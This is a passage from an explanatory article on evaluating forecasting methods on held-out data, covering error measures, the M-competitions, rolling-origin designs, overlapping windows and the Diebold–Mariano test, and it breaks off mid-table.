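# Hold-out evaluation of forecasting methods: the last observations of each series and the pooling of held-out points

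## How forecasting methods are compared on data they have not seen

A time series is a record of one quantity at successive dates, such as a shop's monthly sales or a country's yearly output. A forecasting method uses the past values of a series to estimate its future values. Methods range from repeating the last known value to training a neural network on thousands of series at once, and hold-out evaluation is the usual way to choose between them. An evaluator removes the last observations from a series, has each method forecast them using only the earlier ones, and compares the forecasts with the actual values. The earlier observations are the estimation sample, and the removed ones, called held-out points, make up the hold-out sample. (Machine-learning researchers call these the training and test sets, and econometricians call them in-sample and out-of-sample data.) Because one series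 yields only a handful of held-out points, evaluators normally repeat the exercise on many series and pool the errors, which means combining them in a single average or a single test. Most of the difficulty in interpreting these comparisons begins with pooling.

### Why a close fit to the past is not enough

Checking how closely each method fits the data already in hand is quicker than holding data out, but a close fit does not guarantee a good forecast. For example, a museum's visitor counts over eight years, in thousands, might be 100, 106, 103, 110, 115, 111, 119 and 121 (invented figures). A polynomial of degree seven has eight coefficients, so its curve can pass exactly through all eight points. The residuals, meaning the gaps between the observed and fitted values, are then all zero, and no method can fit more closely. The same curve forecasts minus 174 thousand visitors for the following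 year.

Methods with many adjustable parameters commonly over-fit, using some of those parameters to match accidents of the estimation sample that do not recur. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a section of a forecasting textbook, rates over-fitting as just as bad as missing a real pattern. The damage is small when there are few parameters. In the textbook's example, a method with one estimated parameter, applied to the Dow Jones index, has a typical residual of 22.5 points and a typical error of 22.7 points on genuine one-day-ahead forecasts. A neural network has far more parameters, so its residuals can understate its forecast errors by much more. Residuals also measure only one-step-ahead errors, whereas a user may need forecasts for a whole year.

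How much to hide is a matter of judgement. The textbook suggests hiding about a fifth of the series, and at least as many observations as the number of steps ahead the user needs to forecast. Duke University's *Simple forecasting models*, a set of course notes, suggests trying half when data are very plentiful. After the evaluation, the forecaster should refit the chosen method to all the data, including the hidden part.

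### One short series, worked through

Suppose the museum's record in fact runs to twelve years and the evaluator hides the last four. Year 8 is then the forecast origin, the last date whose data a forecast may use. The horizon is the number of periods between the origin and the value to forecast, so year 9 lies at horizon 1 and year 12 at horizon 4. Write $T$ for the origin, $h$ for the horizon, $y$ for an observed value and $\hat{y}$ for its forecast. The forecast error is

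$$e_{T+h} = y_{T+h} - \hat{y}_{T+h}.$$

The evaluator compares two simple methods. The naive method repeats the last known value, 121, for every future year. The drift method adds the average yearly change in the estimation sample, (121 − 100) / 7 = 3, for each year ahead, so it forecasts 124, 127, 130 and 133. The evaluator then looks at the held-out values.

| Year | Horizon | Observed | Naive forecast | Naive error | Drift forecast | Drift error | Absolute error, naive minus drift |
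|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 120 | 121 | −1 | 124 | −4 | −3 |
| 10 | 2 | 126 | 121 | 5 | 127 | −1 | 4 |
| 11 | 3 | 125 | 121 | 4 | 130 | −5 | −1 |
| 12 | 4 | 131 | 121 | 10 | 133 | −2 | 8 |

Errors of opposite sign would cancel in a plain average, so evaluators take either their absolute values or their squares. With $H$ held-out points, the mean absolute error and the root mean squared error are

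$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} |e_{T+h}|, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} e_{T+h}^2}.$$

The naive method has an MAE of 5 and an RMSE of 5.96, while the drift method has an MAE of 3 and an RMSE of 3.39. RMSE gives large errors extra weight because it squares them. The naive method's error of 10 in year 12 accounts for 100 of its total squared error of 142, but only half of its total absolute error.

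Whether to give large errors extra weight, as squared error does, depends on how much harm they do. Everette Gardner, then a supply officer in the US Navy, defended squared error in Armstrong and Lusk's *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* (1983), arguing that large errors can be disastrous because a factory cannot change its capacity quickly. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir explain in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) that absolute error favours the median of the possible outcomes, while squared error favours their mean. For a product that sells nothing on most days, the median is zero, so a method that always forecasts zero can look good on absolute error while being useless for deciding how much to stock.

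### Errors without units

MAE and RMSE are both in the units of the data. Thousands of visitors and millions of dollars cannot sensibly go into one average, so anyone who pools different series needs a measure without units. The oldest answer is to divide each error by the observed value and report a percentage. This breaks down when the observed value is zero, and it means little for a quantity such as temperature in Celsius, whose zero is arbitrary. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error, or sMAPE, divides by the average of the observed value and the forecast instead:

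$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{200\,|e_{T+h}|}{|y_{T+h}| + |\hat{y}_{T+h}|}.$$

For the museum, the symmetric mean absolute percentage error is 4.0% for the naive method and 2.4% for drift. Despite its name, the measure gives a larger error when a forecast is too low than when it is too high by the same amount. If the observed value is 100, a forecast of 90 has an error of 10.5% and a forecast of 110 has an error of 9.5%, so methods that forecast slightly high have a small advantage. Observed values near zero remain a problem, because the forecast is usually near zero too, which makes the denominator very small.

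Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed a different yardstick, the mean absolute scaled error or MASE. It divides the error in the hold-out sample by the average one-step error that the naive method makes within the estimation sample:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} |y_t - y_{t-1}|}.$$

The museum's yearly changes up to year 8 were 6, −3, 7, 5, −4, 8 and 2, with an average size of 5. That gives a MASE of 1.0 for the naive method and 0.6 for drift. For seasonal data, the denominator uses the change since the same season a year earlier. MASE is undefined only if the denominator is zero, which happens when all past values are identical or, for seasonal data, when every value equals the one a year earlier.

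A method with a MASE above 1 is often no worse than the naive method, because the denominator measures the error of forecasts one step ahead, which are much easier to make than forecasts many steps ahead. In the textbook's Dow Jones example, with forecasts for 42 trading days, the drift method was the best of three with a score of 2.79, while the naive method scored 3.32.

### The loss differential

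A loss is whatever penalty the evaluator attaches to an error, for instance its absolute value or its square. The loss differential of two methods A and B at one held-out point is the loss of A minus the loss of B:

$$d_{T+h} = L(e^{A}_{T+h}) - L(e^{B}_{T+h}).$$

A positive value means that B came closer. With absolute error as the loss, A as the naive method and B as drift, the museum's four loss differentials are −3, 4, −1 and 8 (last column of the table). Their mean, 2, is the difference between the two MAEs. The separate values are more informative than the mean because they show that drift's whole advantage comes from one busy year, the last. The first three add up to zero, so if the record had ended in year 11, the methods would have tied. Both would have had absolute errors of 1, 4 and 5, so they would also have tied on squared error.

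Tests of whether two methods differ in accuracy usually apply Diebold and Mariano's 1995 procedure to these differentials. Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, found that MASE fits this procedure well, while various other measures lack the statistical properties it requires. One difference is that MASE divides both methods' errors within a series by the same constant, so the differentials keep their pattern, whereas the divisor in sMAPE contains the forecast itself and therefore changes from method to method.

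### How the convention spread

Large-scale comparisons are fairly recent. Hyndman's *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions* starts with work at the University of Nottingham, which led Paul Newbold and Clive Granger to compare methods on 106 series in 1974. Five years later Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon tried many more methods on 111 series, and simple ones did well compared with elaborate statistical models. Some members of the Royal Statistical Society reacted badly to this result. Chris Chatfield suggested that Makridakis and Hibon were "more at home with simple procedures" than with the sophisticated ones they had tried.

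Makridakis answered with a larger trial in which experts ran their own methods. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reported forecasts by 24 methods for up to 1001 series, up to six periods ahead for yearly data, eight for quarterly and eighteen for monthly. One family of models took more than an hour per series, so its expert and two others worked on a subsample of 111. Again the complex methods were not reliably better, and the order of the methods changed with the error measure. Hyndman credits the study, which became known as the M-Competition, with turning researchers' attention from the mathematical properties of models to the quality of their forecasts.

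A small second round, with 29 series, ran in real time. Makridakis and Hibon (2000), in *The M3-Competition*, used 3003 series and called the exercise a final attempt to settle the matter. *The M4 Competition* later used 100,000 series and aimed to replicate and extend the earlier rounds. *M5 accuracy competition* (2021) describes the fifth round, which used about 42,000 series of daily sales at Walmart.

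The competitions' scoring changed over time. In the first competition, a few series with large numbers could outweigh the rest. Chatfield later found that five of the 1001 series dominated the rankings by RMSE, as Armstrong and Collopy (1992) recount in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*. Hyndman and Koehler advised against every measure used in the first competition and M3. As a compromise, M4 scored entrants on both sMAPE and MASE.

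### Why the last observations and not random ones

In much of statistics, the evaluator hides observations at random and repeats this until each has been hidden. This uses the data more fully, but it changes the task for a time series. Suppose the evaluator hides only the museum's year 4, when 110 thousand people came, and leaves year 3 (103 thousand) and year 5 (115 thousand) visible. The midpoint of the neighbours is 109 thousand, an error of 1 thousand. The naive method, forecasting from year 3, would give 103 thousand, an error of 7 thousand. The midpoint uses year 5, which a forecaster in year 3 would not have. Some methods also cannot run on a series with gaps.

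Hewamalage and colleagues cite work by Bergmeir and others showing that random hiding can still be valid for purely autoregressive models, which predict each value from a fixed number of preceding ones. The series has to be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time, and the model has to capture its patterns well enough to leave no correlation in the errors. Competition organisers cannot count on either condition across thousands of series and dozens of methods. Hiding a single block at the end is also practical for them, because they can publish everything before the cut and withhold the rest.

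Each series contributes only a few held-out points, all close together in time, so organisers compensate by using many series. The 1982 competition had 181 yearly, 203 quarterly and 617 monthly series, which gave a method that ran on all of them up to 13,816 held-out points. To check whether the differences between methods might be due to chance, Makridakis and colleagues ran an analysis of variance, a standard test for differences between group averages. For the monthly data it used 233,225 degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of independent pieces of evidence the test assumes. This is one less than 617 series times 18 horizons times 21 methods, because the test treated every error as an independent observation.

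The paper conceded that its errors did not follow the normal distribution, as the test requires, and that its series were not a random sample. In the commentary that Armstrong and Lusk edited, Newbold argued that nobody can draw a random sample of all time series, so formal inference from such results is impossible. He also doubted whether any of the test's assumptions held. Later competitions have many more series but still have this problem. The M5 series, for example, are grouped and correlated, and some are sums of others.

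Drift won on the museum's data because of year 12. If a wet summer that year had filled a thousand museums in the same country, the evaluator would have 4,000 held-out points and a decisive win for drift, but might have learned about little more than one summer's weather. When the same event affects many series, their pooled held-out points can provide much less evidence than the same number of independent points.

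## Cutting each series: one final block or several origins

A pooled comparison begins by cutting every series. The evaluator decides where the cut falls, how many times to forecast across it, and what to refit between forecasts. These decisions can greatly increase the number of forecast errors without adding any observations, and they sometimes change which method ranks first.

### The length of the final block

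The simplest design has a single origin, as in the museum example. The evaluator decides how far ahead the users need forecasts, say 18 months, and hides the last 18 months of every series. Each method is then fitted to the earlier data and produces 18 forecasts at once, for horizons 1 to 18. M4 used this design for its monthly series, and M5 hid the last 28 days of its daily sales.

The block is usually as long as the longest horizon. If it is shorter, the longest forecasts have no actual values to compare with. A longer block holds out extra months that no forecast reaches and that the methods could have used. The held-out observations are also the most recent ones, which are often the best guide to what comes next.

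Holding out a final block removes a larger share of the data from shorter series. According to *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026), the 48,000 monthly series in M4 have a median of 202 observations before the cut, so the 18 held-out observations make up about 8% of a typical series. A quarter of the series have 82 or fewer observations before the cut, and for those the block takes up 18% or more.

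A short history hurts some methods more than others. Ebrahim and colleagues compared AutoARIMA, which chooses and fits a linear model for each series separately, with TimesFM-3, a large neural network that Google trained on many series and released in August 2026 for use on new series without further fitting. On the final 18 months of 1,000 M4 series, with the full history available, the MASE was 0.939 for AutoARIMA and 0.929 for TimesFM-3. When both methods were given only the 24 months before the cut, it rose to 1.175 for AutoARIMA and 1.046 for TimesFM-3. Two years contain only two seasonal cycles, which is very little for estimating a seasonal pattern. On simulated seasonal series of that length, AutoARIMA never chose a seasonal model.

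Evaluators often respond by dropping short series, which changes the population they are studying. Ebrahim and colleagues drew their 1,000 M4 series only from those with at least 120 observations before the cut. About a third of the M4 monthly series are shorter than that, and the median history in their sample was 281 months, compared with 202 for all M4 monthly series. Results on such a sample favour methods that need long histories, and they are a poor guide to forecasting a product launched two years ago.

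Machine-learning methods often need a further cut, because their developers set aside a validation block just before the hold-out sample to choose settings and decide when to stop training. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026), for example, reserves 180 days for this and trains on the data before them. Unless the developer refits the network afterwards, it is not trained on the last 180 days before the origin, whereas a classical method in the same comparison may use every day up to the origin.

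### From one origin to several

Forecasting the last 18 months of a series from a single origin gives only one forecast at each horizon. If a method does badly 12 months ahead, the evaluator cannot tell whether the method is weak at that horizon or the twelfth month was unusual.

Rolling-origin evaluation moves the forecast origin forward and forecasts again. Hewamalage and colleagues trace an early description to Armstrong and Grohman in 1972. The standard treatment is Tashman's *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy* (2000). According to Hewamalage and colleagues, Tashman wanted enough forecasts at every horizon, and errors that do not depend on one phase of the business cycle. An 18-month block that starts just before a recession gives 18 errors that all reflect that recession. The choice of date can also affect the result of a statistical test. Machine-learning papers often call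 the same procedure time series cross-validation or prequential evaluation.

Here is what four designs extract from the same 18 hidden months.

| Design | Forecasts at horizon 1 | At horizon 6 | At horizon 12 | At horizon 18 | Forecasts in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One origin, 18 months ahead | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| New origin every month, as far ahead as the data allow | 18 | 13 | 7 | 1 | 171 |
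| New origin every month, always 6 months ahead | 13 | 13 | none | none | 78 |
| New origin every 6 months, always 6 months ahead | 3 | 3 | none | none | 18 |

The first and last designs both give 18 forecasts. The last gives three at each horizon because it stops at six months. The second design gives only one forecast at horizon 18, since only the first origin has 18 held-out months after it. Repeated forecasts at the longest horizon require holding out more months than that horizon, and many series are too short for that.

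A guide on the R Project site to a rolling-origin function uses a series of 25 observations, eight origins and forecasts up to three steps ahead. If the first origin is observation 15, every origin has three hidden values after it, and the evaluator gets eight forecasts at each horizon. If the first origin is observation 17, each method starts with two more values to learn from, but the last two origins run out of data, leaving eight forecasts at horizon 1, seven at horizon 2 and six at horizon 3. The guide suggests the later start for small samples. The averages at different horizons then cover slightly different dates, but this is a minor drawback when the alternative is to fit a model to very few points.

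Some research questions require several origins. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026) concerns how much a forecast for a given date changes as new data arrive, which takes at least two forecasts of that date to measure. It keeps M4's last 18 observations and M5's last 28 as the hold-out samples but rolls the origin through them.

### What a method may relearn at each origin

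When the origin moves forward, the evaluator has to specify how the method may use the new observations. Tashman distinguishes updating, which feeds in the new values as inputs but keeps the method's coefficients fixed, from recalibration, which estimates the coefficients again. The evaluator also chooses whether the estimation sample expands, so that every origin uses all data since the start, or keeps a fixed length, dropping the oldest observation whenever it adds a new one.

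The museum had 121, 120, 126, 125 and 131 thousand visitors in years 8 to 12. Suppose the evaluator now forecasts only one year ahead, from origins in years 8, 9, 10 and 11. The evaluator can obtain the average yearly change for the drift method in three ways.

| Method | Error in year 9 | Year 10 | Year 11 | Year 12 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1 | 6 | −1 | 6 | 3.50 |
| Drift, updated only (change stays at 3) | −4 | 3 | −4 | 3 | 3.50 |
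| Drift, refitted to all years so far | −4 | 3.5 | −3.9 | 3.5 | 3.72 |
| Drift, refitted to the latest eight years | −4 | 4 | −4.3 | 3.9 | 4.04 |

Drift did much better from the single origin in year 8, with an MAE of 3 against 5, but one year ahead it ties at best. Both results are valid, because a method that ignores a trend falls further behind with each year of the forecast horizon. Drift therefore gains most at long horizons, and the rolling design in the table only tests forecasts one year ahead. The differences between the three versions of drift are too small to mean anything with four errors each, but differences of that size can decide a ranking in a large pool.

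Tashman recommends rolling origins, recalibration (refitting the model at each origin) and more than one test period for individual series. Hewamalage and colleagues note that this refitting is normal for classical methods such as exponential smoothing. Developers of machine-learning models mostly feed in the new data and retrain only from time to time, because training takes a lot of computation. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) compares several retraining schedules for models trained on many series at once.

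*The cost of ensembling* (2025) reports that most practitioners prefer an expanding estimation sample, particularly when series are short. Dropping old data makes sense when the series used to behave differently. Doing so makes little difference to exponential smoothing, which already largely discounts the distant past. Hewamalage and colleagues think that dropping old data may help machine-learning models that treat all past stretches of a series alike. For short series, they suggest expanding the sample at first and then fixing its length once it is long enough.

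How often models are refitted can change which one wins, even when the held-out points are identical. *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation* (2026) compares two designs on daily readings of PM10, a measure of airborne particles, with forecasts one to seven days ahead. Both score the last two years of each monitoring station's record. One trains each model once, on the first 75% of the earlier history, and the other retrains it every month. The study counts a reversal when the first design's winner fails to win under the second on at least four of the seven horizons, and it finds such reversals. Stale data could be part of the cause, since the first design never uses the last quarter of the earlier history for fitting. The study therefore includes a variant without that gap.

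### Why overlapping windows repeat information

An origin's window is the stretch of dates its forecasts cover. Consecutive windows overlap when the origin moves by less than the length of the window. With an 18-month horizon and a new origin every month, they share 17 months, so an unusual month can enter the average up to 18 times, each time forecast from a different number of months ahead.

The forecasts in overlapping windows also go wrong for the same reasons. For the naive method this is easy to work out. Its error at horizon $h$ is the sum of all the changes in the series between the origin and the target date:

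$$e_{T+h} = y_{T+h} - y_T = \sum_{j=1}^{h} (y_{T+j} - y_{T+j-1}).$$

Take two origins $k$ periods apart, with $k$ smaller than $h$. Their errors at horizon $h$ have $h-k$ of these changes in common. If the changes are independent of one another and equally variable, the correlation between the two errors is

$$1 - \frac{k}{h}.$$

At a horizon of 12 months, errors from neighbouring monthly origins thus have a correlation of 0.92, and the correlation reaches zero only when the origins are a full year apart. At horizon 1, errors from consecutive origins have no monthly change in common. Moving the origin one month at a time therefore adds a good deal of evidence about accuracy one month ahead and much less about accuracy a year ahead. In the table of four designs, the 18 forecasts at horizon 1 are separate trials, whereas even the first and last of the seven at horizon 12 share six of their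 12 monthly changes. Other methods have more complicated errors, but an unforeseen change still affects every forecast made before it.

The household electricity study forecasts daily demand in 38 houses for the next 30 days from 48 origins a week apart, which gives 48 × 30 × 38 = 54,720 forecasts for each version of each model. The test period has 359 days, so these forecasts cover only 13,642 actual values, each used about four times on average. All 48 origins fall on a Sunday, so every one-day-ahead forecast is for a Monday. The one-day-ahead score may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on Fridays, when demand in that city may well be different. Origins eight days apart would have covered every day of the week.

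Some researchers warn against treating overlapping windows as separate trials. *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series* (2026) uses 400-day windows that move one day at a time, so neighbours share 399 days. It reports the percentage of windows with a positive result only to describe how long an effect persisted, and explicitly not as a count of independent replications. The same issue arises outside forecasting, as in *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (2026), where the task is to classify people's activities from wearable sensor data. Cutting the recordings into windows that overlap by 75% produces about four times as many test cases as cutting them without overlap, from the same recordings of the same people.

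An average error computed from overlapping forecasts is still valid, but it looks more certain than it is because the number of forecasts has grown faster than the amount of evidence.

### Which design comes nearest to the true error

Researchers can check a hold-out design by treating the last part of a series as the unknown future. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, did this for 11 designs. They used each design to estimate a forecasting model's error from the first 70% of a series. They then refitted the model to that whole 70%, forecast the remaining 30% and treated the error on those forecasts as the true error. The best design was the one whose estimate was closest to it.

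One of the 11 designs, a single hold-out, fitted the model to the first 70% of the available data and tested it on the rest. Repeated hold-out chose ten origins at random, fitting the model to the stretch before each origin and testing it on a shorter stretch after it. Five designs moved through the series in order, testing the model on the next observation or block and then adding it to the fitting data. The other four were forms of cross-validation, in which every part of the data takes a turn as the hidden part, so the model is often fitted to observations later than those it forecasts. One of these hid observations at random, another hid contiguous blocks, and the last two also removed the neighbours of the hidden observations from the fitting data.

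Three stationary artificial processes each supplied 1,000 series of 200 values. Another 62 series were real, with 949 to 3,000 half-hourly, hourly or daily values each, on subjects such as water consumption in Porto, share prices of aerospace companies and river flow. The forecasting model learned rules that predict the next value from recent ones. Two other kinds of model led to similar conclusions.

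On the artificial series, cross-validation generally beat the single hold-out, which agrees with earlier work by Bergmeir and others. Cerqueira and colleagues objected that this earlier work had given cross-validation many test blocks and hold-out only one, and that it had relied on stationary series. On the first artificial process, the single hold-out ranked last of all 11 designs, while repeated hold-out did better than every form of cross-validation, though its rank varied a lot from series to series. Cross-validation did better on the second process, and the designs differed little on the third.

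The order changed on the real series, where repeated hold-out had the best average rank and the single hold-out was also among the best. A stationarity test split the series into 31 stationary and 31 non-stationary ones. Among the stationary series, ordinary random cross-validation came first and repeated hold-out second. Among the non-stationary series, random cross-validation was one of the worst designs, and the two hold-out designs were the best.

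Cross-validation also tended to underestimate the error the model went on to make, while the designs that preserve time order tended to overestimate it. One would expect an underestimate when a model has been fitted to the observations on both sides of a hidden value, as with the museum's year 4. The overestimate probably arises because hold-out tests a model fitted to less data than the final model, which is fitted to the full 70%.

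These results are good evidence for keeping time order when a series may change, and reasonable evidence for using several origins. They do not show which design is best for comparing methods. Cerqueira and colleagues measured how well a design estimates the size of one model's error, whereas the aim of a competition is to find which method has the smaller error. A design that overstated every method's error by a tenth would still rank the methods correctly. All the forecasts were also one step ahead, the horizon at which test windows from successive origins overlap least. The "true" error of each series came from one final stretch, which may have been unusual.

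### A thousand windows or three

Recent benchmarks differ enormously in how many origins they use. Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *QUITOBENCH*, evaluated ten methods on 1,290 series of application traffic from the payment platform Alipay. They moved the window one time step at a time. If the hold-out sample has $T_{\text{test}}$ observations and the horizon is $H$, the number of windows per series is

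$$W = T_{\text{test}} - H + 1.$$

QuitoBench contrasts this with GIFT-Eval, an earlier benchmark that uses non-overlapping windows and allows at most 20 per series. At long horizons, a GIFT-Eval series may have only one or two windows. The next table compares the QuitoBench window counts with the number of non-overlapping windows that would fit in the same hold-out sample.

| Data | Horizon (steps) | Windows one step apart | Windows without overlap |
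|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly, about 1,536 hidden values | 48 | 1,489 | 32 |
| Hourly | 288 | 1,249 | 5 |
| Hourly | 512 | 1,025 | 3 |
| Ten-minute, about 590 hidden values | 48 | 543 | 12 |
| Ten-minute | 288 | 303 | 2 |
| Ten-minute | 512 | 79 | 1 |

The last row is the extreme case. Each window covers 512 of about 590 values, so 434 values lie in all 79 windows. The hidden data span about four days. (Elsewhere Xue and colleagues give 552 hidden values for the hourly series, which would allow 505 windows at the shortest horizon instead of 1,489.)

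Xue and colleagues argue that the dense windows make the error estimate for each series far more stable. Windows that start every 48 hours always start at the same hour of the day, so a method that happens to forecast well from that hour benefits every time. Moving one hour at a time averages over all 24 starting hours, and the result no longer depends on where the first window begins. But the windows still cover only 64 days, so if traffic was unusual in those two months, all 1,489 windows fall in that unusual period. The hidden values also count unequally, since those in the middle of the block appear in many more windows than those at its ends.

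Xue and colleagues rightly average over the windows first, so each series contributes one error for each combination of method and settings.

Ebrahim and colleagues instead used up to three origins per series in their study of TimesFM-3, which gave 2,932 windows from 1,000 long M4 series. The origins were 12 months apart and the horizon was 18 months, so neighbouring windows overlap by six months. They therefore averaged each series' errors over its origins and compared methods with the series as the unit, so their tests had at most about 1,000 independent observations, not 2,932. They had also planned to run the Diebold–Mariano test, but dropped it because it has no power with three origins per series.

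The last of the three windows is M4's official hold-out block. Ebrahim and colleagues also scored this block by itself, so their figures show how adding the other two origins changed the results.

| Method | MASE, up to three origins | MASE, official block only |
|---|---|---|
| Combination of three classical methods | 0.907 | 0.929 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.914 | 0.929 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.923 | 0.939 |
| AutoETS (exponential smoothing) | 0.951 | 0.966 |
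| Theta (trend extrapolation) | 0.970 | 1.006 |
| Seasonal naive (same month a year earlier) | 1.280 | 1.306 |

Every method scores between 0.015 and 0.036 better with three origins, so the official block was probably somewhat harder to forecast than the periods before it. The order of the methods is the same in both columns, except that the combination and TimesFM-3 tie on the official block. With three origins, the test detected no difference between TimesFM-3 and either the combination or AutoARIMA.

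So the extra origins confirmed a ranking that 1,000 series had already given. Because the M4 series do not all end on the same date, even a single block per series covers many periods. Extra origins might add more for data like the Alipay series, which all end on 19 August 2023. They would need to be spread over more months in a longer hold-out sample, because extra windows within the same few weeks cannot bring in new conditions.

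## What the hold-out sample of a single series can show

Moving the origin forward yields many forecasts from one series, but one method may still have a lower average error than another by luck. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2012) gives the example of two forecasts of US inflation, one from a survey of professional forecasters and the other from the prices of inflation-indexed bonds. Suppose their mean squared errors over some period are 1.80 and 1.92. The survey has the lower error, but one of the two would have had a lower error even if both were equally accurate in the long run. The usual check on whether such a difference could be luck is the Diebold–Mariano test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995.

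### From loss differentials to a test statistic

The test uses only the loss differentials $d_1, \dots, d_n$ of the two methods at $n$ successive dates, all for forecasts at the same horizon. The evaluator tries to reject the null hypothesis that the differentials have an expected value of zero, meaning that neither method is more accurate. To do so, the evaluator divides the mean differential $\bar d$ by its standard error, which measures how far the sample mean typically falls from the true mean.

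If the differentials were independent, the variance of their mean would be their own variance divided by $n$. Differentials from one series are rarely independent. A method that ignores a trend, for instance, tends to lose for many months in a row. Let $\gamma_k$ be the covariance between differentials $k$ periods apart, so that $\gamma_0$ is the variance. The variance of the mean adds up the covariances of all pairs of dates:

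$$\text{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\gamma_{|s-t|} = \frac{1}{n}\left[\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\gamma_k\right].$$

When the covariances fade within a few periods and $n$ is much larger than that, the factor $1-k/n$ is close to 1 for every term that matters. The bracket is then close to the long-run variance $\omega^2$, and the test statistic divides the mean by the standard error that follows from it:

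$$\omega^2 = \gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma_k, \qquad DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2/n}}.$$

If the methods are equally accurate and $n$ is large, the statistic approximately follows the standard normal distribution, so it falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time. An evaluator who rejects the null hypothesis outside that range will therefore wrongly find a difference in about one in twenty comparisons between equally accurate methods.

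The result assumes only that the differentials are covariance stationary, meaning that their mean and variance stay the same over time and the covariance between two of them depends only on how far apart they are. The errors need not be normally distributed, and the two methods' errors may be correlated with each other. Diebold describes the test as "almost embarrassingly" simple. *Econometrica* rejected the paper with a quarter-page report expressing bewilderment that anyone would care about the subject. The paper had more than 3,000 citations by August 2012.

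The evaluator still has to estimate the long-run variance, and sample covariances at long lags are computed from very few pairs of dates. For forecasts $h$ steps ahead, Diebold and Mariano included only the lags up to $h-1$, because the errors of the best possible forecasts are correlated only when their windows overlap. Real forecasts are not the best possible, so many evaluators include further lags, with weights that shrink as the lag grows.

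In short samples the estimate also tends to be too small, because it measures the spread of the differentials around their own mean and not around the true one. In 1997 David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed multiplying the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

and comparing the result with Student's t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, whose thicker tails make rejection harder. With 24 differentials, the factor is 0.98 for forecasts one step ahead and 0.52 for forecasts 12 steps ahead.

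### Two years of monthly forecasts

Suppose an evaluator hides the last 24 months of a series and has two methods forecast each one a month ahead. The 24 loss differentials have a mean of 0.10 in favour of method B and a standard deviation of 0.5. If they were independent, the standard error of the mean would be $0.5/\sqrt{24} = 0.102$ and the t-statistic would be 0.98.

Now suppose that consecutive differentials have a correlation of 0.3, and that the correlation decays geometrically, to 0.09 at two months, 0.027 at three months and so on. The long-run variance becomes

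$$\omega^2 = \gamma_0\left[1 + 2(0.3 + 0.3^2 + 0.3^3 + \dots)\right] = \gamma_0\,\frac{1+0.3}{1-0.3} \approx 1.86\,\gamma_0.$$

The standard error rises to 0.139 and the statistic falls to 0.72. The 24 months contain about as much information as 13 independent months. An evaluator who followed the $h-1$ rule would include no lags for these one-step forecasts and would report a statistic of 0.98.

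Neither value comes near 1.96, so the evaluator cannot rule out luck. If the mean and the spread stayed the same, the statistic would grow with the square root of $n$ and would reach 2 when

$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 0.5}{0.10}\right)^2 \times 1.86 \approx 186.$$

That is fifteen and a half years of held-out monthly data. Even then, a true advantage of 0.10 would pass the test only about half the time, because the sample mean is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. An 80% chance of detecting the advantage (a power of 80%) would require about 364 months, or 30 years. With only 24 months, the mean would have to be about 0.28, more than half the standard deviation, for the statistic to reach 2.

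### One origin gives one observation

A single final block with forecasts for horizons 1 to 18 supplies 18 differentials, but they do not fit the test.

Each held-out error of a series belongs to a different horizon, so the errors need not share a mean or a variance. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, compared two forecasts of euro-area inflation one to eight quarters ahead: a simple model that predicts each value from the previous one, and a rolling average of the past ten years. The model's mean squared error was 0.135 one quarter ahead and 1.312 eight quarters ahead. Its average advantage over the rolling average was 0.835 at one quarter, shrank at every longer horizon, and became a disadvantage of 0.121 at eight quarters. Averaging the errors over all eight quarters mixes horizons at which different methods are better.

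The standard error is an even greater problem. Forecasts from the same origin all miss the same early shocks, so the last forecast in the block can be correlated with the first, and the evaluator has to allow for every lag. But including every lag at full weight always makes the estimated long-run variance zero, because deviations from a sample mean add up to zero. The museum's four differentials were −3, 4, −1 and 8, with a mean of 2. Their deviations from the mean are −5, 2, −3 and 6, which give a variance of 18.5 and covariances of −8.5, 6.75 and −7.5. The estimated long-run variance is therefore $18.5 + 2 \times (-8.5 + 6.75 - 7.5) = 0$. The correction factor of Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold is also zero when $n$ equals $h$.

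One block is in effect a single observation of how two methods compare from one starting point, so it has no spread to measure. The test suits a long run of forecasts at one fixed horizon from successive origins. For single blocks, evaluators need versions of the test that use many series.

### When one method stays wrong for years

Strong serial dependence can invalidate the test even when there are plenty of forecasts. Coroneo and Iacone simulated a quantity that depends on a constant, a persistent predictor and random noise. One forecast used only the predictor, and the other used only the constant. They set the constant so that the two forecasts were equally accurate, or so that the first had a mean squared error lower by 1, which equals the variance of the noise. They ran the test 10,000 times on samples of 50 forecasts. The next table gives the percentage of runs in which the test rejected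 equal accuracy at the 5% level.

| Persistence of the predictor | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
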